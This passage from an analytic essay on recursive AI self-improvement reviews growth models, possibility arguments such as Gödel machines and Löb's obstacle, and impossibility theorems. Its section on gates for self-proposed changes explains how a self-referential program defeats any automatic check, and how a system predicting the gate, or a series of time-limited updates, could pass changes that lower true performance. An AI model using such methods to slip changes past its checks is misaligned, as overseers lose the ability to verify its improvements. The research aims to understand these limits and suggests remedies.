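Cunningham and colleagues define a closely related threshold that partly avoids this problem. They ask when AI progress could speed up with no growth in human labour or computing power from outside, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

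In their loop, more research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, higher efficiency raises AI capability, and higher capability adds to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Efficiency accelerates if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, because each 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of more than 1%.

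They assume that each 1% increase in research effort raises efficiency by 1%, since both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch's index, which rises by about 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

The evidence for the last link is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in programming work. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of less than 0.6%. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have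 had to become nearly twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the factor of four is very likely an overestimate. They also think the return per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result of this calculation doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. If Epoch made its points ten times smaller, a 1% gain in efficiency would add 0.65 points instead of 0.065, each point would add a tenth as much to research effort, and the product would stay the same. The paper defines capability as the number e raised to the power of the index, which turns the 16 points between the two Claude models into a factor of nearly nine million. This factor resembles Thorstad's 33 million, but the result here doesn't depend on believing that one model is nine million times as capable as the other. Capability only links efficiency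 to research effort, and those are the quantities that need a proper scale.

The result is much more sensitive to the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues take their threefold yearly gain in efficiency from a study of the first stage of training, but they also list a tenfold estimate for the whole development process. Using the tenfold figure and keeping the other inputs the same roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% they derived from the survey. The model then implies that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. METR's note describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and the conclusion is just as tentative because it reverses when one disputed input changes.

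In this model, efficiency at reaching given levels of performance accelerates, but the gains need not extend to everything people call intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that becomes very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, while other abilities lag for lack of data. Optimisation itself can also stall. If training requires two computations that use equal resources, and AI reduces the resources needed for one of them to zero, overall efficiency only doubles.

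## What it takes to show that self-improvement is possible

Models of growth assume that AI can improve AI. Other arguments are meant to establish this, either by pointing to something that already exists or by proving a theorem about an idealised machine. How much support they need depends on the kind of possibility. A consistent description is enough to show that self-improvement is logically possible, and one real case is enough to show that it is physically possible. Showing that it is practically possible also requires a workable method, and even then it may never happen.

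### Proof, evidence and mere possibility

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, sets the strictest standard. It discusses beliefs about things that are both weighty and unseen, such as the belief that the singularity, here meaning the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, will come within about a century. It recognises three views about when such a belief is acceptable. Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument, empiricists require direct perception of the thing itself, and fideists think one ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord find no good deductive argument for the singularity and nothing to perceive, so they conclude that people who believe in it are fideists. They allow that fideism may be respectable in religion, but not in science or engineering.

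This classification leaves out most of what people reasonably believe about the future. Seismologists expect a major earthquake in California within the next hundred years. The event is weighty and nobody can see it yet, but they base their belief on records of past earthquakes and measurements of strain in the rock, not on faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow for a moderate rationalism that accepts an "evident" argument in place of a proof. If the seismologists' argument counts as evident, believers in the singularity may offer one of the same kind, which should then be judged by its evidence.

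Their own evidence against the singularity was that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine built to hold a conversation. Large language models have made that claim false. It was weak evidence even at the time, because a machine's failure to talk in one year is a poor guide to what machines will do within a century.

Thorstad asks for strong evidence instead of proof. He says it is not enough to show that long periods of extremely fast growth are physically possible, that nothing we know rules them out, or that a few considerations point that way. Twenty heads in a row from a fair coin is physically possible, but the chance is about one in a million. Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is also improbable before we look at the evidence, because it involves so much growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9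 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

How much evidence is enough depends on how likely the explosion seemed beforehand. If someone gives it a chance of 1 in 1,000, evidence that is twenty times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it is not raises that chance to about 2%. If they start at 1 in 10, the same evidence raises it to about 69%. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is therefore only as strong as his case for a low starting probability, which consists mainly of examples of growth that slowed down. The demand also applies only to ambitious claims, and not to modest ones such as the claim that a translation program can reduce its own errors.

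A proof of possibility still has a use, because it refutes anyone who says that no machine could ever do such a thing.

### What brains and evolution establish

Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Whether people can build something equivalent is a question of practical possibility. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that even if they can, this leaves open whether self-improvement is possible. Given enough time, people might build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could build another equal, which could build a third, and so on forever without any of them surpassing its maker. In Chalmers's notation, G′ would equal G for every system, so his first condition would fail.

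Hall calls a learner universal if it can improve itself without limit. He asks whether anything could be universal, and whether people are. Animals suggest a negative answer. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People learn fast in childhood and then level off. Attempts to build self-improving programs had also gone badly by the time Hall wrote. The best known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, were designed to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Both seemed to work well at first, then stalled. Such experiences led many researchers to speak of a "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall accepts that many particular programs can't do this, but questions the inference that no program can.

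Hall contrasts AM with evolution. AM stalled because a search that builds on its own results has ever more combinations to try. The same problem should have stopped evolution at single-celled life, yet evolution went on to produce brains. Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might adapt it for software. Evolution does show that a process without foresight can keep producing new abilities for billions of years. It is weaker evidence about machines that design their successors, because no animal designs its offspring, and evolution took place across a whole planet over an enormous amount of time.

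Hall relies most on the example of the scientific community. Memory, ageing and death limit each scientist, but he sees no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. Anyone who can build one human-level machine can build many and have them work together as scientists do. Building machines no more intelligent than ourselves would then be enough after all, since a large enough group of them could improve without limit. He concludes that universality is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it.

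This is a good argument for expecting a great deal from a large group of human-level machines. But the record of science is also consistent with a limit that nobody has yet approached. Scientists have improved their theories and instruments, but not their brains, so the record contains no example of a mind that redesigned itself. The scientific community also grew, and Thorstad's figures on drugs and semiconductors show that continued progress took more and more research. Hall expected any explosion to be slower than people imagined because it would require a whole community.

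He treats speed separately. Extrapolating from the past growth of computing power, he predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster on equally expensive hardware. It could read a book in a second and complete a college course in ten minutes. Such a machine would get a great deal done, but speed cannot remove a limit on what a mind can learn. If chimpanzees could not build an AI in any amount of time, chimpanzees that thought a thousand times faster could not build one either.

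### Von Neumann's automata

A lathe is more complicated than the screws it makes, and it is tempting to think that every machine must be more complicated than its products. The mathematician John von Neumann called this supposed limit the "complexity barrier". According to Hall, his search for machines that could get past it led him to study self-reproduction. His design has three main parts:

- A constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
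- A copier, which duplicates descriptions.
- A controller, which runs the constructor and the copier and then attaches the new copy of the description to the new machine.

The three parts together form a machine, M. If M receives a description of itself, it builds another M and gives it a copy of the description, so M reproduces. If the description also includes a further part D, M builds a machine consisting of M and D, which can reproduce in turn. This offspring is more complex than its parent, so there is no general complexity barrier.

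Von Neumann worked this out for an idealised world, but living cells reproduce in a similar way, by copying a description and building from it. The construction is weak as an argument about intelligence because the parent did not invent D. D was in the description from the start, so somebody else had to put it there or it had to arise from chance changes, as in evolution. D could also be useless, since an extra part makes a machine more complex even if the part does nothing. Von Neumann thought that above some critical size the process could become explosive, with each automaton producing others of greater potential. His construction permits this but gives no reason to expect it.

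### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that does look for its own improvements. It may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and earns rewards, and a proof searcher. Both belong to the code that it can rewrite.
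2. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the environment as far as they know it, and the initial software. The axioms also specify the utility to be increased, such as the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The searcher tries out many small programs. Each can propose a rewrite and build up a proof about it, using only axioms, rules of inference and recorded observations, so an invalid step can never enter a proof.
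4. The search is for a theorem of one particular form, that switching to the proposed rewrite at a stated time yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
5. When the searcher finds such a theorem, and the stated time has not passed, the machine runs the rewrite. This may replace everything in the software, including the proof searcher.

In step 4, the value of not switching includes the benefit of any better rewrite the machine would find later, because it would keep searching. Suppose the machine has a million time steps left and completes one task every 1,000 steps. A proposed rewrite would take 10,000 steps to install, halve the time per task and delete the proof searcher. The machine would complete 1,980 tasks if it switched, compared with 1,000 if it never changed its software. But if another 100,000 steps of searching would turn up a rewrite that quarters the time per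 task and also takes 10,000 steps to install, the machine would complete 3,660 tasks by waiting. The theorem about the first rewrite would then be false, and the machine should not switch to it.

According to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for a later alternative. But axioms that do not contradict one another can still describe the wrong computer or the wrong world. If they understate how often the memory fails, the machine may prove that a rewrite is useful and ruin itself by making it. Schmidhuber proposes a version with probabilistic hardware to allow for such errors, but its probabilities would also have to be right.

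Schmidhuber acknowledges that there are environments and utility functions for which the machine could never prove the theorem it needs, and that a real machine can benefit from an improvement only if it finds the proof within its limits of time and memory. This doesn't worry him, because humans "cannot do much either" if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. That is hard to accept, since programmers constantly improve software by testing it, without proving anything. In his defence, the machine can use its observations in a proof, and the proof can be about expected reward, so test results can count as evidence as long as the axioms specify what to infer from them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, tests its changes instead of proving that they are useful.

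The search could also take far too long. In Schmidhuber's basic method, each program gets a share of the search time that shrinks with its length. If there are ten possible instructions and the program that finds the proof is thirty instructions long, it gets about one step in 10³⁰. A computer running a billion steps per second would need about 30 trillion years to give that program a single step. A Gödel machine could in principle replace this method with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof that the replacement was worthwhile.

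In the theorem, "better" means higher utility, not greater intelligence. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This change is a provably optimal self-improvement, but it leaves the machine stupid and unable to improve itself further.

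### A nearly fastest algorithm

The utility in a Gödel machine can be almost anything. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, considered only speed. Given any exactly specified problem, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, his algorithm uses 10% of the computer's time to search all possible proofs for ones showing that a program solves the problem correctly within some time limit. It uses another 10% to calculate those limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest limit found so far.

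Hutter proved that, for every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit for p, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and c and d are constants that depend on p but not on x. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, as long as that program's time limit is quick to calculate. Nobody needs to know the program in advance.

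The constants make the algorithm impractical, and Hutter calls his bounds on them "tremendous". If the shortest proof about p is 1,000 bits long, roughly the length of this sentence, the algorithm may have to check 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidate proofs, or about 10³⁰¹. The ordinary method could multiply tables with fewer than about 10¹⁰⁰ rows before the search had checked that many. Schmidhuber remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe. Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could reduce the constants.

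His algorithm also does not improve itself. It finds better programs for the problem it is given, but its way of searching never changes. It is relevant to self-improvement because one short, fixed program can, in principle, find nearly the best provable method for any exactly specified problem. Anyone using it to create better AI still has to specify what a better AI is.

### A simulated self-improver

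*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) exactly defines one class of recursive self-improvers. Each works with a finite set of programs, and each program has a score, where lower is better. The current program generates another at random, using its own fixed probabilities. If the new program has a lower score, it replaces the current one and generates the next candidate. A program's score is the expected number of steps needed to reach the best program from it, so a lower score means a greater ability to find good programs.

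Wang gives an example with four programs, of which program 1 is the best. Program 3 generates each of the four with equal probability, so a system that only used program 3 would need four steps on average to find program 1. But program 2 generates program 1 three times out of four. If the system switches to program 2 when program 3 generates it, the expected number of steps falls to about 2.67.

In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the programs added about the same number of steps. With a million programs, all 100 runs reached the best one. Wang concludes that efficient recursive self-improvement may be possible.

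But each program in these simulations is only a list of probabilities that Wang drew at random, and does not write code. The efficiency also depends on having the scores beforehand. Calculating them requires knowing which program is best, and Wang acknowledges that the calculation takes longer than checking every program one by one. The search resembles a game of "warmer or colder", in which a child finds a hidden object quickly only because the person giving the hints already knows where it is. Wang suggests scoring programs by how well they do on test tasks, but leaves open how the process would behave if such scores were noisy or biased.

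### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Another odd property of Hutter's algorithm, noticed by the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas, is that it could never choose itself. It considers only programs that its proof system can prove correct, and the system cannot prove Hutter's algorithm correct, because such a proof would also establish that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A mathematician who assumes that the system is consistent can still show that the algorithm is correct.

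A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes the difficulty more general. Write □p for "p is provable in this system". Löb's theorem is then

□(□p → p) → □p

If a system can prove the statement "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Even if the hypothesis is false, it seems safe to say that if it is provable, then it is true. But a system that could prove this statement could also prove the hypothesis, and so would be able to prove something false.

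Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that this restricts a machine that may act only on what it has proved. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same axioms and rules. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement A, and the machine would be permitted to act if it had proved A itself. The machine can infer from the report that A is provable, but it cannot in general infer that A is true, so it still may not act. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed.

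Checking a proof is easy if the proof exists and is short. A machine that builds a successor has a harder task, because it has to approve in advance actions that the successor will base on proofs nobody has found yet. LessWrong's *tiling agents* uses "tiling" for agents that keep creating similar or slightly better versions of themselves, and calls the failure of trust between them the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine may avoid this obstacle when a rewrite merely produces the same results sooner, since it could prove this by comparing the two programs. But it may not when the benefit depends on its successor being right about new theorems.

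One partial solution is to let the machine act on A whenever it has proved that A is provable, which deals with the assistant's report. Weaver shows that this is not enough. Suppose the machine needs to know that every step of an endless plan is safe. It might prove that each step can be proved safe and still be unable to prove that every step is safe.

Another approach is to give the parent stronger axioms than its successor. If the designers add the axiom that everything provable in the old system is true, a parent using the new system can rely on proofs in the old one, but not on proofs in a system as strong as its own. To cover ten generations, the designers would have to start with a system ten levels stronger. Each successor would then have weaker axioms than its parent, which is awkward for a process meant to make machines better at reasoning.

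Weaver's own proposal uses assertible statements, meaning statements that have a perfect rational justification. He adds rules for assertibility to ordinary arithmetic, but leaves out any rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It can also use the fact that each step is provably safe to derive that the statement "the whole plan is safe" is assertible. Weaver shows that the system proves no false statement of arithmetic if the original axioms are true. The designers could then permit the machine to act on assertible statements, but they would have to decide for themselves that assertibility is good enough.

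In a related approach, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two alternatives to standard logics of knowledge and belief, several of which become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. The alternatives avoid this problem by changing the assumptions. Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself avoid it, because Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

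Designers can also require less than proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that accepts a change to itself only when statistical evidence keeps the risk of error within a fixed limit. The underlying model stays frozen, and the system may change only the software around it and a small component that steers it. The system can therefore only choose among kinds of behaviour that the frozen model already produces.

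Löb's theorem therefore limits what a machine can prove about its successors, but not how good they can be. The same is true of Majumdar's theorem about self-certification, because a machine can build a better successor without proving that the successor is better. This obstacle to proof matters most to someone who wants a guarantee that a long series of machines will stay safe or keep the same goals, and it does very little to rule out self-improvement itself.

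### Checking a claim of possibility

When an argument cites such a result, a reader can ask which kind of possibility the result establishes and which bridge premise would be needed to establish a stronger kind. The table applies these questions to the claim that machines could make themselves more and more intelligent.

| Result | What it shows to be possible | Bridge premise needed |
|---|---|---|
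| Human brains | Human-level intelligence (physically) | People can build an equal, and equals can build something better |
| Von Neumann's automata | A machine that builds a more complex one (logically, and physically if cells count) | Greater complexity brings greater skill at design |
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | A program that rewrites itself only when this is provably best (logically) | Useful proofs are short enough to find, and higher utility requires more intelligence |
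| Hutter's algorithm | Nearly the best provable speed on large inputs (logically) | The constants can shrink enormously, and creating better AI is a well-defined problem |
| Wang's model | Quick recursive improvement within a finite set (logically) | A cheap test can identify the programs that are better at finding programs |

None of the theorems shows that self-improvement is practically possible. Most of the additional premises needed to show this are about the resources required, and only experience with real machines can settle them. The results also can't be combined to argue that machines can surpass their makers (von Neumann), that they can do it by rewriting themselves (Schmidhuber), and that they would be nearly as fast as possible (Hutter), because "better" means more complex in the first case, higher in utility in the second and faster in the third. A machine that improves in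 one of these ways may get worse in the other two.

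## What impossibility theorems rule out

A proof that self-improvement is impossible has to cover every machine, including those nobody has thought of. Proofs that general exist for exactly defined tasks. The best-known example, the halting problem, shows that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Critics of AI have offered similar results against general intelligence and self-improving machines. Several of these are correct theorems, but they are narrower than the conclusions people draw from them.

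### Four questions to put to a theorem

A reader can find out how much an impossibility result rules out by asking:

- **Does its formal notion match the ordinary one?** A theorem about Turing machines or probability distributions applies to intelligence only through a bridge premise.
- **Does it cover every case or only the worst?** The halting problem has no general solution, but anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will stop.
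- **Does it demand perfection?** A proof that no doctor can diagnose every illness correctly would be no reason to close the hospitals.
- **Does it assume a system closed to outside data and tools?** A prisoner in a windowless cell can't work out whether it is raining, but can find out by telephone.

Worst-case theorems, though limited, still matter to anyone who needs a guarantee or faces an opponent who can choose the case.

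### A gate for proposed changes

Many AI systems now propose changes to their own code or instructions. An automatic check, such as a set of tests or a second model acting as reviewer, then decides whether to apply each change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, investigate whether such a check can be fully reliable. Their model has three parts:

- The current system p and the proposed replacement q are both programs.
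- The gate is a program that examines p and q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q.
- Every program has a true score. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the program eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The replacement is an improvement if its score is higher.

A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both. Suppose that somebody has built one, and that p simply outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now let q be the following program:

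1. Run the gate to find out whether it accepts q as a replacement for p.
2. If it accepts, output 0.
3. If it rejects, output 1.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

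The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also covers gates that toss coins. If such a gate gave the wrong answer at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and pick the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the proof rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

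A weaker requirement is that a procedure find some improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues show that no procedure can meet this requirement for every possible way of generating proposals, even if it can read the code that generates them.

The formal notion of improvement matches the ordinary one well, since the score can be almost anything. But the theorem covers only the worst case, and q is a peculiar program that does good work only if the gate rejects it. The theorem also rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. It is easy to build a gate with just one of these properties, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A Gödel machine, which makes only changes that it can prove useful, has a sound gate that misses infinitely many improvements but may still accept infinitely many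 others.

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check, or gate, can guarantee both safety and progress for every possible proposal. They state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates. The limit matters in practice when the system making the proposals can learn to predict the gate's decisions, because it may then find changes that pass without being improvements.

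They add that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not purely a computer program. This exception may be smaller than it looks, because if a computer could in principle reproduce the person's judgement, q could run that reproduction and the proof would apply to the person too. Human engineers would then also lack a perfect gate, yet they have still been able to improve software.

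Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) similarly prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. They also construct programs that can simulate and rewrite themselves, so they clearly do not regard the first result as an obstacle to self-modification.

### Checking proposals within a time limit

The impossibility disappears if the designers limit how long each program may run, how many proposals the gate considers, and how long the system may take to generate each one. The gate can then simply run every program and compare the results. Suppose that the current program outputs 0, the limit is 100 steps, and there are three proposals:

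- Program A outputs 1 after 500 steps.
- Program B outputs 0 after 10 steps.
- Program C outputs 1 after 60 steps.

The gate stops A after 100 steps and scores it 0. It scores B 0 and C 1, and accepts C. If programs are judged only by what they do within 100 steps, the gate never accepts a non-improvement and always finds an improvement if the list contains one. But A is also an improvement by the true score, and if C had not been on the list, the gate would have reported that there was nothing to accept.

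The program q is no longer a problem. To compute the gate's decision, q has to run the gate, which may spend 100 steps on each proposal. By the time q has the decision, its time is up, so it scores 0.

The time limit creates a different problem when there are many rounds. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the score within the limit but lowers the true score. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

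| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In each round, the program gets faster at one task and stops attempting another. The gate approves all three updates, although the last version can do only half of what the first could. No program here is designed to trick the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the system with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. For real systems, this example is probably more worrying than the impossibility theorem, because every real test has a time limit and few proposals resemble q.

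### Bringsjord's argument from classes of computation

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that the theory of computation refutes the case for superintelligence. His argument, as Chalmers restates it, distinguishes Turing-level machines, which can compute only what a Turing machine can, from super-Turing machines, which could do more, such as solve the halting problem. Ordinary AI is Turing-level, and Turing-level machines can never create super-Turing ones. Bringsjord concluded that a series of machines starting from ordinary AI will never reach superintelligence.

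This conclusion requires the premise that a superintelligent machine would have to be super-Turing. Chalmers rejects that premise because intelligence does not depend on computational class. If people are Turing-level, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, despite enormous differences in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the upper limit of intelligence within that class. Belonging to a higher class also wouldn't guarantee much intelligence in the ordinary sense, since a device that could solve the halting problem and do nothing else would be super-Turing.

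Chalmers also points out that the theorem assumes a closed system. It limits what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI could send out ordinary instructions for assembling equipment that uses those processes, much as people who can't fly have built aircraft.

Bringsjord also argued that humans are already super-Turing and AI cannot be, so AI will never even reach the human level. Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are super-Turing. If they are, their brains presumably use some natural process that goes beyond computation, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use it too.

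The underlying theorem sets a permanent limit on software. A program will never solve the halting problem on an ordinary computer, however many times it improves itself. This rules out superintelligence on such computers if it is defined as the ability to answer every mathematical question, but hardly anyone defines it that way. A machine could surpass people at everything they can do without coming near this limit.

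### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, who would define intelligence as learning efficiency in 2019, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can do better than chance across all possible problems.

A small example shows why the theorem is true. A program sees the first two results of three coin tosses and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each of the four possible beginnings occurs in two of them, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every program therefore gets exactly four of the eight right, whether it looks for patterns or ignores the first two results.

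Eliezer Yudkowsky's main point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) is that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but problems in the real world are not all equally likely. For example, a real coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is much more likely to land heads again than tails. If all sequences were equally likely, we could learn nothing about the next toss from those thousand.

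Yudkowsky compares several methods of prediction. One always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Another is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to that within a couple of hundred tosses, and it adapts equally well to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule only settles on a probability of 1/3, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts nearly every toss.

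The person is more general than Laplace's rule, and the rule is more general than the fixed 73%, because each does well in a wider range of situations that actually occur. If the coin turns out to be fair, the person and the rule can still do almost as well as someone who always said 50%. Yudkowsky similarly observes that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because the regularities that human brains rely on also hold there.

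This reply is convincing. The theorem's formal notion of general ability includes success at problems without any pattern, which nobody expects of an intelligent system. If the theorem refuted general intelligence in machines, it would also show that people solve problems no better than chance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said it was "not a promising sign" to cite the theorem for any useful claim about the limits of AI.

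The theorem shows that every successful learner has to favour some patterns over others. "General" therefore cannot mean good at every conceivable problem, which agrees with Majumdar's theorem about distributions of tasks. Chollet inferred that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky replies that the problem can be very broad, such as finding the simple process that generated a sequence. The theorem does not establish how good a machine could become at such broad problems.

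### Learning human behaviour from data

Some problems have a solution that would take far too long to find. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take an ordinary computer trillions of years.

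The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. An example is seating wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table. Checking a seating plan takes minutes, but the number of possible plans is astronomical. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Researchers usually prove that a new problem is hard with a reduction, which shows that a fast method for the new problem would also quickly solve one already known to be hard.

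In the 2024 paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys". They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She must find a program, below a given length, that responds acceptably to new situations somewhat more often than random choice would. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a question are acceptable, a random reply succeeds 1% of the time, so her program only has to beat 1% by a modest margin.

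This standard is very low, so the theorem does not depend on demanding perfection. The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem whose input is a source of examples with yes-or-no labels. Either some short program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to determine which. Computer scientists already knew that this was intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any data, she could apply it to these examples and test the program it produced. A program that did noticeably better than chance would show that a perfect one existed, so she would have solved the problem. On the usual assumptions about hard problems, therefore, no such method exists.

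Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the problem to the words "on any data". The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a computer can generate quickly, but the claim is about data on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes differ greatly from random dots. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

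Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human-like cognition" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks learned to do this years ago. We could even use the task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey, which any programmer can solve in a few lines of code.

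A hard problem can have easy cases. The best-known hard problem, SAT, is to choose "true" or "false" for each of a set of variables so that a list of conditions holds. A fast method exists when no condition involves more than two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard requires examining its structure, and van Rooij and colleagues did not do this for human behaviour.

Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, such as encryption, so some human behaviour may be impossible to learn from examples. But learning may become easy if the data includes the intermediate steps or the code of the procedure. If the data leaves out a secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted messages, but neither could another person, so this failure would hardly count against a human-like machine.

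A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable bias for learning human-like behaviour, but says that nobody has proved this. Children do have such a bias, since they learn to behave like other people, but they start with what evolution built into their brains, which engineers may find difficult to reproduce.

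Van Rooij and colleagues argued that the real problem is at least as hard as their result implies, because they gave Dr Ingenia ideal conditions that no real engineer has. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her task harder by requiring her method to cope with arbitrary data. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch publication on language studies, gives a more careful version of the theorem from a talk by van Rooij. It describes learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification makes the claim much more modest, because anyone trying to build such a model will make additional assumptions.

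The theorem proves that no learning method is fast on every kind of data that contains a pattern, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s. It does not prove that human behaviour is hard to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is easy. Proving either would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The lack of a rigorous definition therefore hinders sceptics who want to prove AI impossible as much as it hinders enthusiasts who predict an intelligence explosion.

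### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling the brain

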